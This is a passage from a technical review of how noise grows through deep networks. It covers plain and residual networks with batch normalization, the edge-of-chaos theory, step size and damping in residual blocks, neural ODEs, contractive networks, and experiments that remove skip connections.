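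Labatie passed CIFAR-10 images through 1,000 random networks, each with 200 convolutional layers of 512 channels, and tracked the effective rank, which is the total variance of the signal divided by its variance in the strongest direction. The effective rank approached 1 with depth, which means the images ended up nearly on a line. The deep layers therefore receive little more than a single number that differs between images, even when the images are clean. This is a bigger problem than noise, because the factor by which χ grows per layer also approached 1.

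### Plain networks with batch normalization

Batch normalization centres every channel on zero, so units can no longer be positive for all images. The ReLU keeps reducing the signal-to-noise ratio, and the normalization reduces it further.

The second effect comes from dividing each channel by its standard deviation. For example, a signal might have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both.

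| | Strong direction | Weak direction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal variance before | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Noise variance before | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Signal variance after | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise variance after | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

If each direction has its own channel, normalization lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 5,050 to 198, or from 37 to 23 decibels, because it gives the weak direction, where the noise is relatively strong, as much influence as the strong one. In a random network, where each channel carries a random mixture of the two directions, the ratio falls by 7 decibels on average for the same reason.

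The loss is greater when a few directions hold most of the signal. If the signal and the noise are each spread evenly across all directions, dividing by the standard deviation does no harm. In Labatie's 200-layer networks, the noise stayed evenly spread while the signal became concentrated in a few directions. The lower the effective rank of the signal, the more each normalization step increased χ.

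Deep in these networks, normalization increased χ more than the ReLU did. In a given channel, most images produced values close to zero and a few produced very large ones. With such a distribution, m⁺ and m⁻ are both small, so the ReLU increases χ only slightly. Labatie used only 64 images per network, which limits how extreme the outliers can be. He found that normalization increased χ more when he used more images.

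Since each layer multiplies χ by a factor that stays above 1, χ grows exponentially. Labatie argues that this probably hinders training too, because the later layers receive mostly noise, so their gradients are mostly noise. This might help explain the degradation problem, but it is unclear how much, because the gradients in He and colleagues' plain networks were healthy.

### Residual networks with batch normalization

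Labatie's residual block adds the output r of its residual branch to a running sum:

yₗ = yₗ₋₁ + rₗ, so yₗ = y₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₗ.

Each layer in the branch applies batch normalization, then the ReLU, then a convolution. The block applies nothing after the addition, unlike the block f(x + p(x)).

The branch first normalizes its input, so the size of the running sum does not affect the size of the branch's output. In the simplest case, where y₀ and every r are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the branch contributes half of the sum's variance in the first block, a third in the second and 1/101 in the hundredth. Labatie calls this decline dilution, a term he takes from earlier work.

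Suppose that the layers of one branch together increase the noise-to-signal ratio by a factor d, in standard deviations. After block l, the running sum consists of l parts with the old ratio and one part with a ratio d times as large. Adding up the variances gives

χₗ² = χₗ₋₁² · (l + d²) / (l + 1),

or, with η = d² − 1,

χₗ = χₗ₋₁ · (1 + η/(l + 1))^½.

Labatie's theorem gives upper and lower bounds of this form for branches that differ in variance and in their effect on noise. With skip connections, χ grows roughly as a power of the depth, l^(η/2). Removing them returns the factor per block to d, which makes the growth exponential.

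Suppose each layer increases the noise-to-signal ratio by 5%. After 100 plain layers, χ is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, a loss of 42 decibels. In a residual network with one layer per branch, η is 1.05² − 1 = 0.1025. The first block multiplies χ by 1.025 and the hundredth by only 1.0005. After 100 blocks, χ is about 1.24, a loss of less than 2 decibels.

Real residual blocks usually have at least two layers per branch, and 5% per layer is a mild assumption. The table below also includes the factor of 1.21 that the ReLU alone causes when its inputs follow a centred normal distribution. All three networks have 100 layers.

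| Factor per layer | Plain network | 50 blocks of two layers | 100 blocks of one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | χ = 131 (42 dB) | χ = 1.45 (3.2 dB) | χ = 1.24 (1.9 dB) |
| 1.21 | χ = 200 million (166 dB) | χ = 6.4 (16 dB) | χ = 2.6 (8.2 dB) |

The residual networks do far better in both rows, but a loss of 16 decibels would still lower the signal-to-noise ratio of mildly noisy images from 10 decibels to −6. Dividing the same layers among more blocks reduces the loss, because the effects of layers within a branch still multiply and each branch then has fewer layers.

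Labatie tested the power law on random residual networks with 500 blocks of two layers each. He calculated the exponent from the average factor per layer, and the curve matched the growth of χ very well. The signal kept many of its directions, and its values stayed close to a normal distribution. These networks changed about as much over 500 blocks as the plain networks with batch normalization did over their first 15 layers.

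Dilution requires something to limit the size of the branch's output. In a ReLU network without normalization, the output grows along with the running sum. If the branch preserves the variance of its input, its output makes up half of the new sum in every block, however deep. Each block then multiplies χ² by (1 + d²)/2, so noise again grows exponentially, though more slowly than in a plain network. With d = 1.05, χ reaches 12 after 100 blocks, a loss of 22 decibels, compared with 42 in the plain network and 2 in the residual network with normalization. Batch normalization makes noise grow faster in plain networks but helps to contain it in residual ones, so removing it could change how the two compare.

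### Order and chaos

Earlier studies of random networks tracked how the distance between two inputs changes with depth. A noisy copy of an image is simply a second input that starts close to the first. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, examined plain networks whose layers are so wide that random differences between units average out. This approach is known as mean-field theory. The weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer, and the constants b have variance σ_b². (Neither is related to the noise level σ.)

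In such networks, the average squared size of the sums y settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. The growth of a small disturbance then depends on

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* z)²], with z drawn from the standard normal distribution.

On average, one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random disturbance by χ₁. Because χ₁ is a ratio of variances, its square root is the number to compare with Labatie's χ. Even then, χ₁ measures only the growth of the noise, whereas Labatie's χ also divides by the signal.

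If χ₁ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart with depth, and the network is in the chaotic phase. If χ₁ is below 1, all inputs converge, and the network is in the ordered phase. The boundary, where χ₁ equals 1, is called the edge of chaos.

In an ordered network, noise shrinks as it passes through the layers, but so do the differences between images. Once two images are close together, their difference shrinks at the same rate as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve. With more layers, a classifier at the end must tell images apart by smaller and smaller differences. In a chaotic network, a noisy copy moves away from its original until the two differ as much as two unrelated images do.

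Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a limit on depth. The correlation between two inputs approaches its final value roughly as e^(−l/ξ), and in the ordered phase

ξ = −1 / ln χ₁.

At χ₁ = 0.95, ξ is about 20 layers, and at 0.99 it is about 100. It becomes infinite at the edge of chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues trained plain networks of many depths on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and training succeeded only when the depth was not much greater than ξ. χ₁ also determines how gradients change as they pass back through the layers, so they vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones.

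Dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, adds new noise in every layer. Even identical copies of an image drift apart because they lose different units. As a result, there is no edge of chaos, and ξ is finite for every choice of weights.

Plain networks thus need carefully chosen weights to stay near the edge of chaos. Yang and Schoenholz (2017) found in *Mean Field Residual Networks* that skip connections keep a network near it for many layers under a wide range of settings. They studied fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the values of the previous layer, without batch normalization. The correlation between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially with depth in plain tanh networks, but only as a power of depth in residual tanh networks, so inputs that start out different remain distinguishable through many more layers in the residual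 networks.

The type of nonlinear function matters more for gradients. In tanh residual networks, gradients grow roughly as the exponential of √l, faster than any power of l but slower than an exponential in l. In ReLU residual networks whose branches end in a second set of weights, they grow exponentially. This fits the dilution argument, because tanh never exceeds 1 and so limits the branch's output much as batch normalization does, while ReLU has no upper limit.

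*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) points out that, even at the edge of chaos, the overall size of each signal can quickly settle at a fixed value while the correlations between inputs survive. The network then loses any information the size carried.

### Many short paths

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes a residual network as a collection of paths, which helps explain why noise grows so slowly in these networks. A signal can pass through each block along the residual branch or the skip connection, so a network of n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. A plain network has only one path, which runs through every layer.

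Most paths go through about half of the branches. In a network of 54 blocks (110 layers), more than 95% of paths include 19 to 35 branches. But shorter paths matter most for training. Veit and colleagues sent gradients back along single paths in a trained network and found that the gradient's size at the input fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the path. After they accounted for how many paths there are of each length, almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 branches, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

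Noise moving forward passes through the same Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) as a gradient moving backward, so a path that transmits little gradient should also transmit little noise. The dilution argument leads to a similar conclusion for random networks. The branch in block l contributes a share d²/(l + d²) of the noise variance in the new sum, and adding up these shares gives the average number of branches the noise has passed through. For 54 blocks of two layers each, this average is about four if each layer multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by 1.05 and about seven if the factor is 1.21. In a plain network of the same depth, noise passes through all 108 layers.

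Veit and colleagues also removed parts of trained CIFAR-10 networks. Deleting any one layer of VGG, a plain network, reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a single branch made no noticeable difference, except in the few blocks that reduce the size of the image. Deleting 10 of the 54 branches raised the error from about 6% to only about 20%. Shuffling the blocks also increased the error gradually.

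These results suggest that dilution persists after training, at least in the sense that each branch changes the running sum only slightly. They do not show that residual networks are robust to input noise. Deleting a branch leaves the image intact on the skip connection, but input noise disturbs every path, including the one that consists only of skip connections, which carries the noise in full to the end of the network.

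Veit and colleagues also found evidence that the long paths may not be needed. They trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen branches active at each step, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### When the skip path is not an exact copy

The slow growth of noise also depends on the skip connection carrying its input unchanged. If it multiplied the input by a matrix, the matrices of successive blocks would multiply together, as the layers of a plain network do. Hyper-connections, used in recent language models, do this by replacing the single running sum with several parallel ones, usually four, which each layer mixes with a learned matrix.

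Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured the amplification in a language model with 27 billion parameters. They multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and took the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the product, which is the most that the combined mixing can amplify a signal. It peaked at about 3,000, which an average gain of just over 8% per matrix would produce across 100 matrices. Training also became unstable, and the loss rose suddenly after about 12,000 training steps.

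Manifold-constrained hyper-connections limit this amplification by requiring every mixing matrix to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. Such a matrix computes weighted averages and cannot increase the length of a signal. The product of any number of these matrices has the same properties, so the amplification no longer builds up with depth. In practice, the largest gain was about 1.6 rather than 1, because the training software enforces the constraint only approximately. The final training loss was 0.021 lower than that of an ordinary residual model, so mixing was useful once it was constrained.

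Branches can still cause problems when the skip path is stable. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model that also uses four parallel sums, describes rescaling the branch outputs to stop repeated amplification from producing extreme values deep in the network.

Both changes address the stability of training, and a gain of 3,000 is not the same as a χ of 3,000. If the mixing amplifies signal and noise equally, their ratio stays the same. What the measurements do confirm is that small gains on the skip path can compound in a large trained model, as the theory predicts. (A residual block also resembles one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, where stability depends on the size of the step.)

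### Strong noise, narrow layers and trained weights

These calculations all assume that the noise is small. In the example with a factor of 1.05, an image that starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels reaches 0 decibels after 24 plain layers. The noise is then as strong as the signal and switches many units on or off, which the linear equations do not account for. The 166-decibel loss in the table therefore only means that nothing of the image would be left. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise gives a ratio of −4 decibels at the input, so the theory does not strictly apply to it even in the first layer.

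The formulas also assume wide layers. In narrow layers, the growth factor varies randomly from layer to layer, so the typical network differs from the average one. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, illustrates this with a network whose layers multiply a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The squared distance averaged over many such networks stays the same, but in most of them it shrinks, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99.

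Caesar calculated the size of the effect for fully connected networks. The logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs changes by ln χ₁ + a₁/N per layer on average, where N is the width and a₁ is a negative number that depends on the nonlinear function. For the ReLU with its standard random weights, χ₁ is 1 and a₁ is −2.5. At a width of 128, the squared length of a small disturbance would typically fall to 2% of its original value over 200 layers, while its average over all networks would stay constant. Labatie found the same kind of downward drift in plain networks without normalization. The drift affects both the signal and the noise, so it changes their ratio much less than it changes either one.

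Width also shifts the edge of chaos. For tanh networks of width N with σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar's formula puts the edge at a weight variance σ_w² that is 7.9/N higher than mean-field theory predicts. At a width of 64, the formula gives a shift of 0.12, and his simulations gave 0.14. A network that mean-field theory places exactly on the edge is therefore slightly ordered in practice. With many hundreds of channels, the correction per layer is small, but it adds up with depth.

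The assumption of random weights is the most serious limitation. Random branches produce noise that is unrelated to the noise on the skip connection, so the two add up instead of cancelling. A trained branch could output the negative of the noise in its input, which would remove that noise when the branch's output is added to the skip connection. The layers of a trained plain network could average noise away, as a blur filter does. In both cases χ could fall below 1, which the theory for random ReLU networks rules out.

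Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, describe "lazy" learning, in which training hardly changes the distribution of a network's weights. Results for random weights should apply best to networks that learn this way. When a network learns features, its internal representations adapt to the task, and predictions based on its initial state become less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that a network's initial state still matters after training. Yang and Schoenholz trained residual networks with different starting weights on MNIST and could predict surprisingly well which would be more accurate on new images. For tanh networks, the best predictor was how much the gradients grew with depth, while for ReLU networks it was how far apart the network moved two different inputs. The ReLU networks did best when this distance was as large as possible without causing numerical errors,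 so strongly amplifying differences between inputs does not necessarily make a network less accurate. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) reports that various feedforward networks perform best when their long-run behaviour is at the edge of chaos.

*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which initializing a network at the edge of chaos was not enough for good accuracy on new data. Accuracy on clean images is also not the same as accuracy under noise. In theory, depth should hurt plain networks with batch normalization far more than residual ones. Testing this requires comparing trained networks that differ only in their skip connections.

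## Step size, damping and continuous-depth networks

A residual block adds a change to its input, as does each step of a standard method for solving differential equations. This resemblance lets researchers study noise in networks with any weights, not only random ones. It has also led them to shrink the residual branch, weaken the skip connection or replace a stack of blocks with one continuous process.

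### A residual block as a step in time

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) specifies how fast x changes at each time t. The forward Euler method solves it approximately by following the current rate of change for a short time h and then calculating the rate again:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h f(xₙ, tₙ).

If h = 1 and f is the residual branch, this is a residual block with no operation after the addition. A stack of N blocks advances x from time 0 to time Nh.

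The skip connection alone does not keep noise from growing. Suppose f(x) = −2.5x. The exact solutions of dx/dt = −2.5x shrink towards zero, so a small disturbance of the starting value dies out. The Euler step turns x into (1 − 2.5h)x, so it multiplies a disturbance by |1 − 2.5h|. At h = 1, the branch moves x past zero to a point farther away on the other side. The factor is 1.5, and after 20 blocks the disturbance is about 3,300 times as large. At h = 0.1, the factor is 0.75, and only 0.3% of the disturbance remains after 20 blocks.

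A skip connection can make a disturbance grow when a plain network would not. If the branch halves its input, a plain block halves the disturbance, while a residual block multiplies it by 1.5.

These examples are linear and change the signal by the same factor as the noise, so the growth alone would not harm a classifier.

Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, give conditions for stability in simplified residual networks with one layer per block. They depend on the eigenvalues λ of the branch's Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. (They are complex numbers if the matrix rotates vectors.) The differential equation is stable if the weights change slowly enough from layer to layer and every eigenvalue satisfies

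Re(λ) ≤ 0,

where Re is the real part. For the network itself to be stable, the step must also be small enough that

|1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

For λ = −2.5, this requires h to be at most 0.8. If λ is positive, no step size helps, because the solutions of the equation itself move apart.

Haber and Ruthotto illustrate the conditions with three networks of ten identical tanh layers and h = 0.1, which move points around a plane. When both eigenvalues are 2, two points that start close together move in opposite directions. When both are −2, all points converge on the origin. This is stable, but differences between inputs fade and gradients vanish, as in an ordered network. When the eigenvalues are i and −i, the points rotate and keep their distances.

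Strictly speaking, the rotating network fails the second condition, because |1 + 0.1i| is about 1.005. Near the origin, distances grow by 5% over the ten layers, which does little harm. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) also proposes designs with nearly imaginary eigenvalues, and notes that stability is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy on new data.

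### A smaller step

The simplest way to apply this idea is to multiply the residual branch F by a constant below 1:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + hF(xₙ).

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, compared h = 0.1 with the usual h = 1. They also bounded the growth of noise. If a disturbance of length ε enters a network of D blocks and changes the output of each branch by at most W, its length at the end is at most

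ε + hDW.

The bound follows from adding up the changes, and it suggests that deeper networks need a smaller h. But it treats W as fixed however much the noise has already grown, so it does not account for any compounding.

A different bound allows for compounding. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) describes stability in terms of the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each branch has a constant of L, a disturbance of length ε therefore grows to at most

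ε(1 + hL)ᴰ.

With L = 1 and 100 blocks, the bound on amplification is about 10³⁰ at h = 1, 14,000 at h = 0.1 and 2.7 at h = 0.01. These are worst cases, in which every block amplifies the disturbance as much as it can.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on noisy data and tested them on clean data, so their experiments do not directly measure accuracy on noisy inputs. For CIFAR-10, they used 218 layers and added Gaussian noise of various strengths to the normalized pixels. For AG-NEWS, a news text dataset, they used 49 layers and replaced a share of the characters at random. With a share of 0.1, "video games" became "vedeo games", and with 0.8 the text was unreadable. Networks with h = 0.1 were more accurate at every noise level, and their accuracy varied less over five runs. The paper plots the accuracies but does not list their values.

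The experiment measures how well a network learns from noisy examples, not how well a trained network handles noisy inputs. The smaller step also helped without noise. As depth increased, accuracy fell at h = 1 but rose or held steady at h = 0.1. At 218 layers, some of the smaller step's advantage on noisy data probably comes from easier training.

Training could also cancel the effect of a small h. A network with h = 0.1 would compute exactly what the original does if the last layer of every branch had weights ten times as large. If the branch ends in batch normalization, multiplying the scale γ and the shift β by ten has the same effect. Changing h therefore affects where training starts and how it proceeds, but not which functions the network can represent.

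In practice, training does not seem to cancel h completely, since accuracy would then be the same for every h. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 20 on CIFAR-10. The best value was near 0.1 for networks with 110 and 218 layers, and anywhere from 0.1 to 2 for networks with 20 layers. Training the 110-layer network often failed when h was 5 or more. A very small h lowered accuracy because the blocks hardly changed their input.

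Weight sizes are less informative. In the second layer of the 218-layer network, they averaged 51 and 106 over training in two runs at h = 1, and 4.5 and 4.1 at h = 0.1, so the weights did not grow to make up for the smaller step. However, batch normalization after a layer divides out the size of its weights, so we can't infer from weight sizes how large the branch's output was. Runs without batch normalization avoid this problem. In those runs, two of five 110-layer networks failed to train at h = 1, and using h = 0.1 made training much more reliable.

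Batch normalization acts somewhat like a small step size. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) finds that, at the start of training, batch normalization shrinks the residual branch relative to the skip connection by a factor of about the square root of the depth. Deep networks could train without batch normalization if each branch ended in a trainable multiplier that started at 1/√d or less, where d is the number of blocks. The starting value mattered even though training could change the multiplier.

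A fixed h = 0.1 shrinks the branch further. If the weights are random and each branch has one layer that multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by 1.21, the dilution argument behind the power-law growth of χ gives a χ of about 1.2 after 100 blocks, instead of 2.6. This suggests that a small step should also help with noisy inputs, at least before training.

### Damping the skip connection

Where Zhang and colleagues shrink the branch, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpolation between Residual and Non-Residual Networks*, weaken the skip connection. They add a damping term to the differential equation, which pulls x towards zero:

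dx/dt = −λx + f(x, t).

Here λ is the strength of the damping, not an eigenvalue. With the step size absorbed into the other terms, the block becomes

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − aₙ)xₙ + fₙ(xₙ),

where aₙ is never negative and training sets it separately for each block. At aₙ = 0 this is a residual block, and at aₙ = 1 it is a plain one. Values between 1 and 2 give the skip connection a negative sign.

In the differential equation, damping lowers the real part of every eigenvalue by λ, which makes disturbances near an equilibrium more likely to die out. In an actual block, the effect depends on the branch. For f(x) = 0.2x, a damping of 0.25 lowers the factor by which each block scales the size of a disturbance from 1.2 to 0.95. For the overshooting branch f(x) = −2.5x, the same damping raises that factor from 1.5 to 1.75.

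Yang and colleagues trained damped and ordinary residual networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the noisy images in CIFAR-10-C. The last column gives the average accuracy under impulse, Gaussian, shot and speckle noise (speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter). ResNeXt-29 is a 29-layer residual network whose branches split into parallel paths. Each figure is the average of five runs.

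| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Four noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 93.6% | 43.8% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-110, damped | 92.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-164 | 94.5% | 45.7% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-164, damped | 92.7% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 96.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| ResNeXt-29, damped | 96.5% | 39.8% | 52.3% |

The damped ResNets make fewer errors under noise and lose less accuracy to it, so they are more robust in both senses. On CIFAR-100, damping raised the average accuracy of ResNet-110 under noise from 25.8% to 34.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 72.7% to 70.6%. A version that also strengthens the branch as damping increases gave similar results for both ResNets.

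The initial value of aₙ controls the trade-off. Yang and colleagues drew it at random from different ranges for the damped ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10:

| Initial damping | Clean | Four noise types |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ResNet-110) | 93.6% | 53.7% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 93.5% | 55.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 93.3% | 62.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 92.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 91.6% | 76.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 90.6% | 79.4% |

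In the last row, accuracy is 26 points higher under noise than without damping, and 3 points lower on clean images. But one of the five runs failed to train, and the averages exclude it.

Two variants support the view that damping causes the gain. One kept aₙ between 0 and 1 with a different function, and the other calculated it from the block's input. In both, training removed nearly all the damping, and accuracy under noise was about 55%, close to the ordinary network's.

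After training, the damped network was far better than the undamped one, although the theory for random weights predicts that it should be worse. Damping stops the running sum from growing, so each new branch still makes up a large share of it and dilution no longer slows the growth of noise. If every aₙ stayed at 0.225 and each layer multiplied the noise-to-signal ratio by 1.05, χ would reach about 9 after the 54 blocks of ResNet-110, compared with 1.5 without damping.

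Damping may help by removing the direct copy of the noisy image. With aₙ at 0.225, the skip connections pass on about a millionth of the input after 54 blocks. The rest of the noise has to go through the branches, where trained filters may average it away. ResNeXt-29 has only nine blocks, so about 10% of the direct copy would survive, which might explain why damping helped it so little. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

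The results suggest that a full-strength skip connection can make a trained network less robust to noise, but they do not show that plain networks are more robust than residual ones, because the noise tests include no plain network. The benefit of weakening the skip connection cannot continue to aₙ = 1 at this depth, since a plain 110-layer network barely learns the task.

### Networks with continuous depth

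If the step size approaches zero while the total time T stays fixed, a stack of residual blocks with smoothly changing weights becomes a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The output is

x(T) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵀ f(x(t), t) dt,

and a numerical solver computes the integral. One set of weights defines f at all times, so the number of steps can change without changing the number of weights.

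Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODEs with ordinary convolutional networks of similar size. They trained both on clean images from three datasets: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, and ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, counting only images that the network classified correctly without noise. The noise levels are evidently on the scale from 0 to 255.

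| Data | σ | Convolutional network | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 100 | 56.4% | 73.2% |
| SVHN | 15 | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| SVHN | 35 | 60.9% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 10 | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 25 | 40.8% | 48.7% |

The convolutional network also has a skip connection, so the experiment does not compare residual networks with plain ones. Yan and colleagues solved the neural ODE with ten Euler steps of 0.1, while the convolutional network takes one full step. The neural ODE is therefore close to a residual network with ten small steps and shared weights, and it also receives the time t as an extra channel. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

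The neural ODE's advantage shrank when both networks also trained on noisy images. At the highest noise level, its lead was 4.5 points on SVHN and 0.7 on MNIST, and the two networks tied on the ImageNet classes. Yan and colleagues also made f independent of time and penalized any change in x after time T, so that the output would settle. These modifications changed accuracy under Gaussian noise by no more than 0.2 points.

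One explanation for the robustness of neural ODEs is that two different solutions of a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) never meet if f is well behaved. With a single variable, a slightly disturbed solution must therefore stay between its neighbours on either side, but those neighbours can move far apart. For example, the solutions of dx/dt = 2.5x never meet, yet a disturbance grows about twelvefold between t = 0 and t = 1. With two or more variables, a solution can pass around its neighbours, so they do not confine it.

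The explanation also requires the network to behave like a differential equation. Exact solutions of dx/dt = −2.5x never cross zero, but Euler's method with h = 1 changes the sign of x at every step. *ResNet After All?* (2020) tested whether trained neural ODEs depend on their step size by solving them again more precisely. A model trained with small steps kept its accuracy, while one trained with large steps became much less accurate. The second model's answers depended on the solver's errors, so results about exact solutions do not apply to it.

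Ordinary residual networks have different weights in each block, so they approximate a differential equation only if the weights also change smoothly with depth (*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, 2022). Training tends to preserve this smoothness if neighbouring blocks start with similar weights, because they then receive similar gradients. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) proves for a simplified design that suitably initialized networks still approximate a differential equation after training. In its setup, all blocks start with the same weights, whereas the usual method draws each block's weights independently.

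The choice of solver can also affect robustness. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) points out that earlier studies did not test this effect. Anumasa and Srijith (2021), in *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, consider neural ODEs more robust than residual networks but still far from robust enough for many vision tasks, and suggest changing the solver to improve them.

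The solver can also make a network look more robust to adversarial attacks than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) reports that neural ODEs resisted attacks only with solvers that choose their own step size, which hide the gradients that the attacks need. With fixed steps, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Tests with random noise don't have this problem because the noise is generated without gradients.

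### Contractive and Lipschitz-bounded networks

One can require a network to be stable rather than rely on training to make it so. One way is to use a contractive differential equation, in which every pair of solutions gets closer together at every moment. This holds when all eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ stay below some negative number, where J is the Jacobian of f. If only the eigenvalues of J are required to be negative, a disturbance can still grow before it dies out. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues at −1, but it can make a disturbance 3.7 times as large by t = 1.

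A related approach keeps a residual network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) studies networks based on negative gradient flows, in which each block moves x downhill on some function. A typical block is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − hWᵀφ(Wxₙ + b),

where φ is the ReLU. It never increases the distance between two inputs as long as h is at most 2/‖W‖², with ‖W‖ the most by which W can stretch a vector. The restriction reduces what the network can compute. For instance, it cannot closely approximate x² where the slope is above 1. This matters less for classification, where multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the answers unchanged.

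The guarantee is of little use against random noise. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two of them can change by up to √2 times the length of the noise. At σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, so the guarantee covers only images with a margin above 7.8. Most of that noise points in harmless directions, so a network may be accurate at noise levels far higher than the guarantee covers.

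Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, tested contraction under random noise. During training, they added a penalty on the convolution filters that pushes a neural ODE towards being contractive. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without it on MNIST, and did the same on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The penalty did not change the average clean accuracy, which was 98% and 88%. Under Gaussian noise, the averages were:

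| Data | Network | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary neural ODE | 65% | 45% | 37% |
| MNIST | Contractive neural ODE | 94% | 79% | 62% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary neural ODE | 75% | 47% | 35% |
| FashionMNIST | Contractive neural ODE | 85% | 72% | 55% |

Under impulse noise, the gains were smaller, between 4 and 14 points.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from contraction itself. Zakwan and colleagues set the contraction rate to 2 and the total time to 0.1, which by their definition guarantees only that disturbances shrink by about 18%, to e^(−0.2) of their original size. Accuracy also hardly changed when they varied the rate from 0.1 to 15. Either the trained networks contract much more than the guarantee requires, or the penalty helps in some other way, perhaps by keeping the filters small.

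The baseline is also weak. At σ = 0.2, the ordinary neural ODE classified only 45% of MNIST digits correctly, and the contractive one 79%. Yan and colleagues' baseline convolutional network reached 98.1% at σ = 50 on a 0–255 scale, which is almost the same noise level if Zakwan and colleagues' inputs run from 0 to 1. The networks differ in design, and Yan and colleagues excluded digits that their network misclassified without noise. But its clean accuracy was about 99.5%, so those exclusions cannot explain its 19-point lead over the contractive network. Zakwan and colleagues tested neither a plain network nor an ordinary residual one, so their results show that the penalty improves a fragile neural ODE, but not that contractive networks are more robust than plain or residual ones.

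## Experiments that change only the skip connection

The effect of skip connections can be tested by removing them from every block, retraining the network and comparing the two versions under noise, with the layers, the number of weights and the data unchanged. *A Mathematical Principle of Deep Learning* (Gai and Zhang, 2021) makes this comparison on photographs, and *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (Lagzi, 2018) makes a similar one on handwritten digits. Both report that the residual network withstood noise better, but something other than the skip connection could also plausibly explain each result.

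### Straight paths on CIFAR-100

Gai and Zhang built residual networks of 20 blocks, five at each of four image sizes, and made plain versions by removing the identity skip connection from each block. They trained one network of each type on CIFAR-100 and added Gaussian noise to the images. The residual network's accuracy fell more slowly than the plain one's as the noise grew, and also did so under adversarial noise, which changed every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Gai and Zhang show these results as curves and give no noise levels or accuracies in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with results from other studies.

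Both networks had learned the training images almost perfectly. The total loss over the training data was 2.075 for the residual network and 1.773 for the plain one, so the plain network did not suffer from the degradation problem. But the best plain network classified only 69.6% of new images correctly, compared with 79.7% for the best residual network. If the networks in the noise test differed this much on clean images, the residual one had fewer errors at every noise level and also lost less accuracy, which makes it more robust in both senses. But a network that is much better on clean images probably also has larger margins, and larger margins alone would make its accuracy fall more slowly as noise increases.

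The residual and plain networks may also have had different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The residual networks did best with five times as much as the plain ones, and Gai and Zhang do not state how much they used in the noise test. Smaller weights could make a network less sensitive to noise, with or without skip connections.

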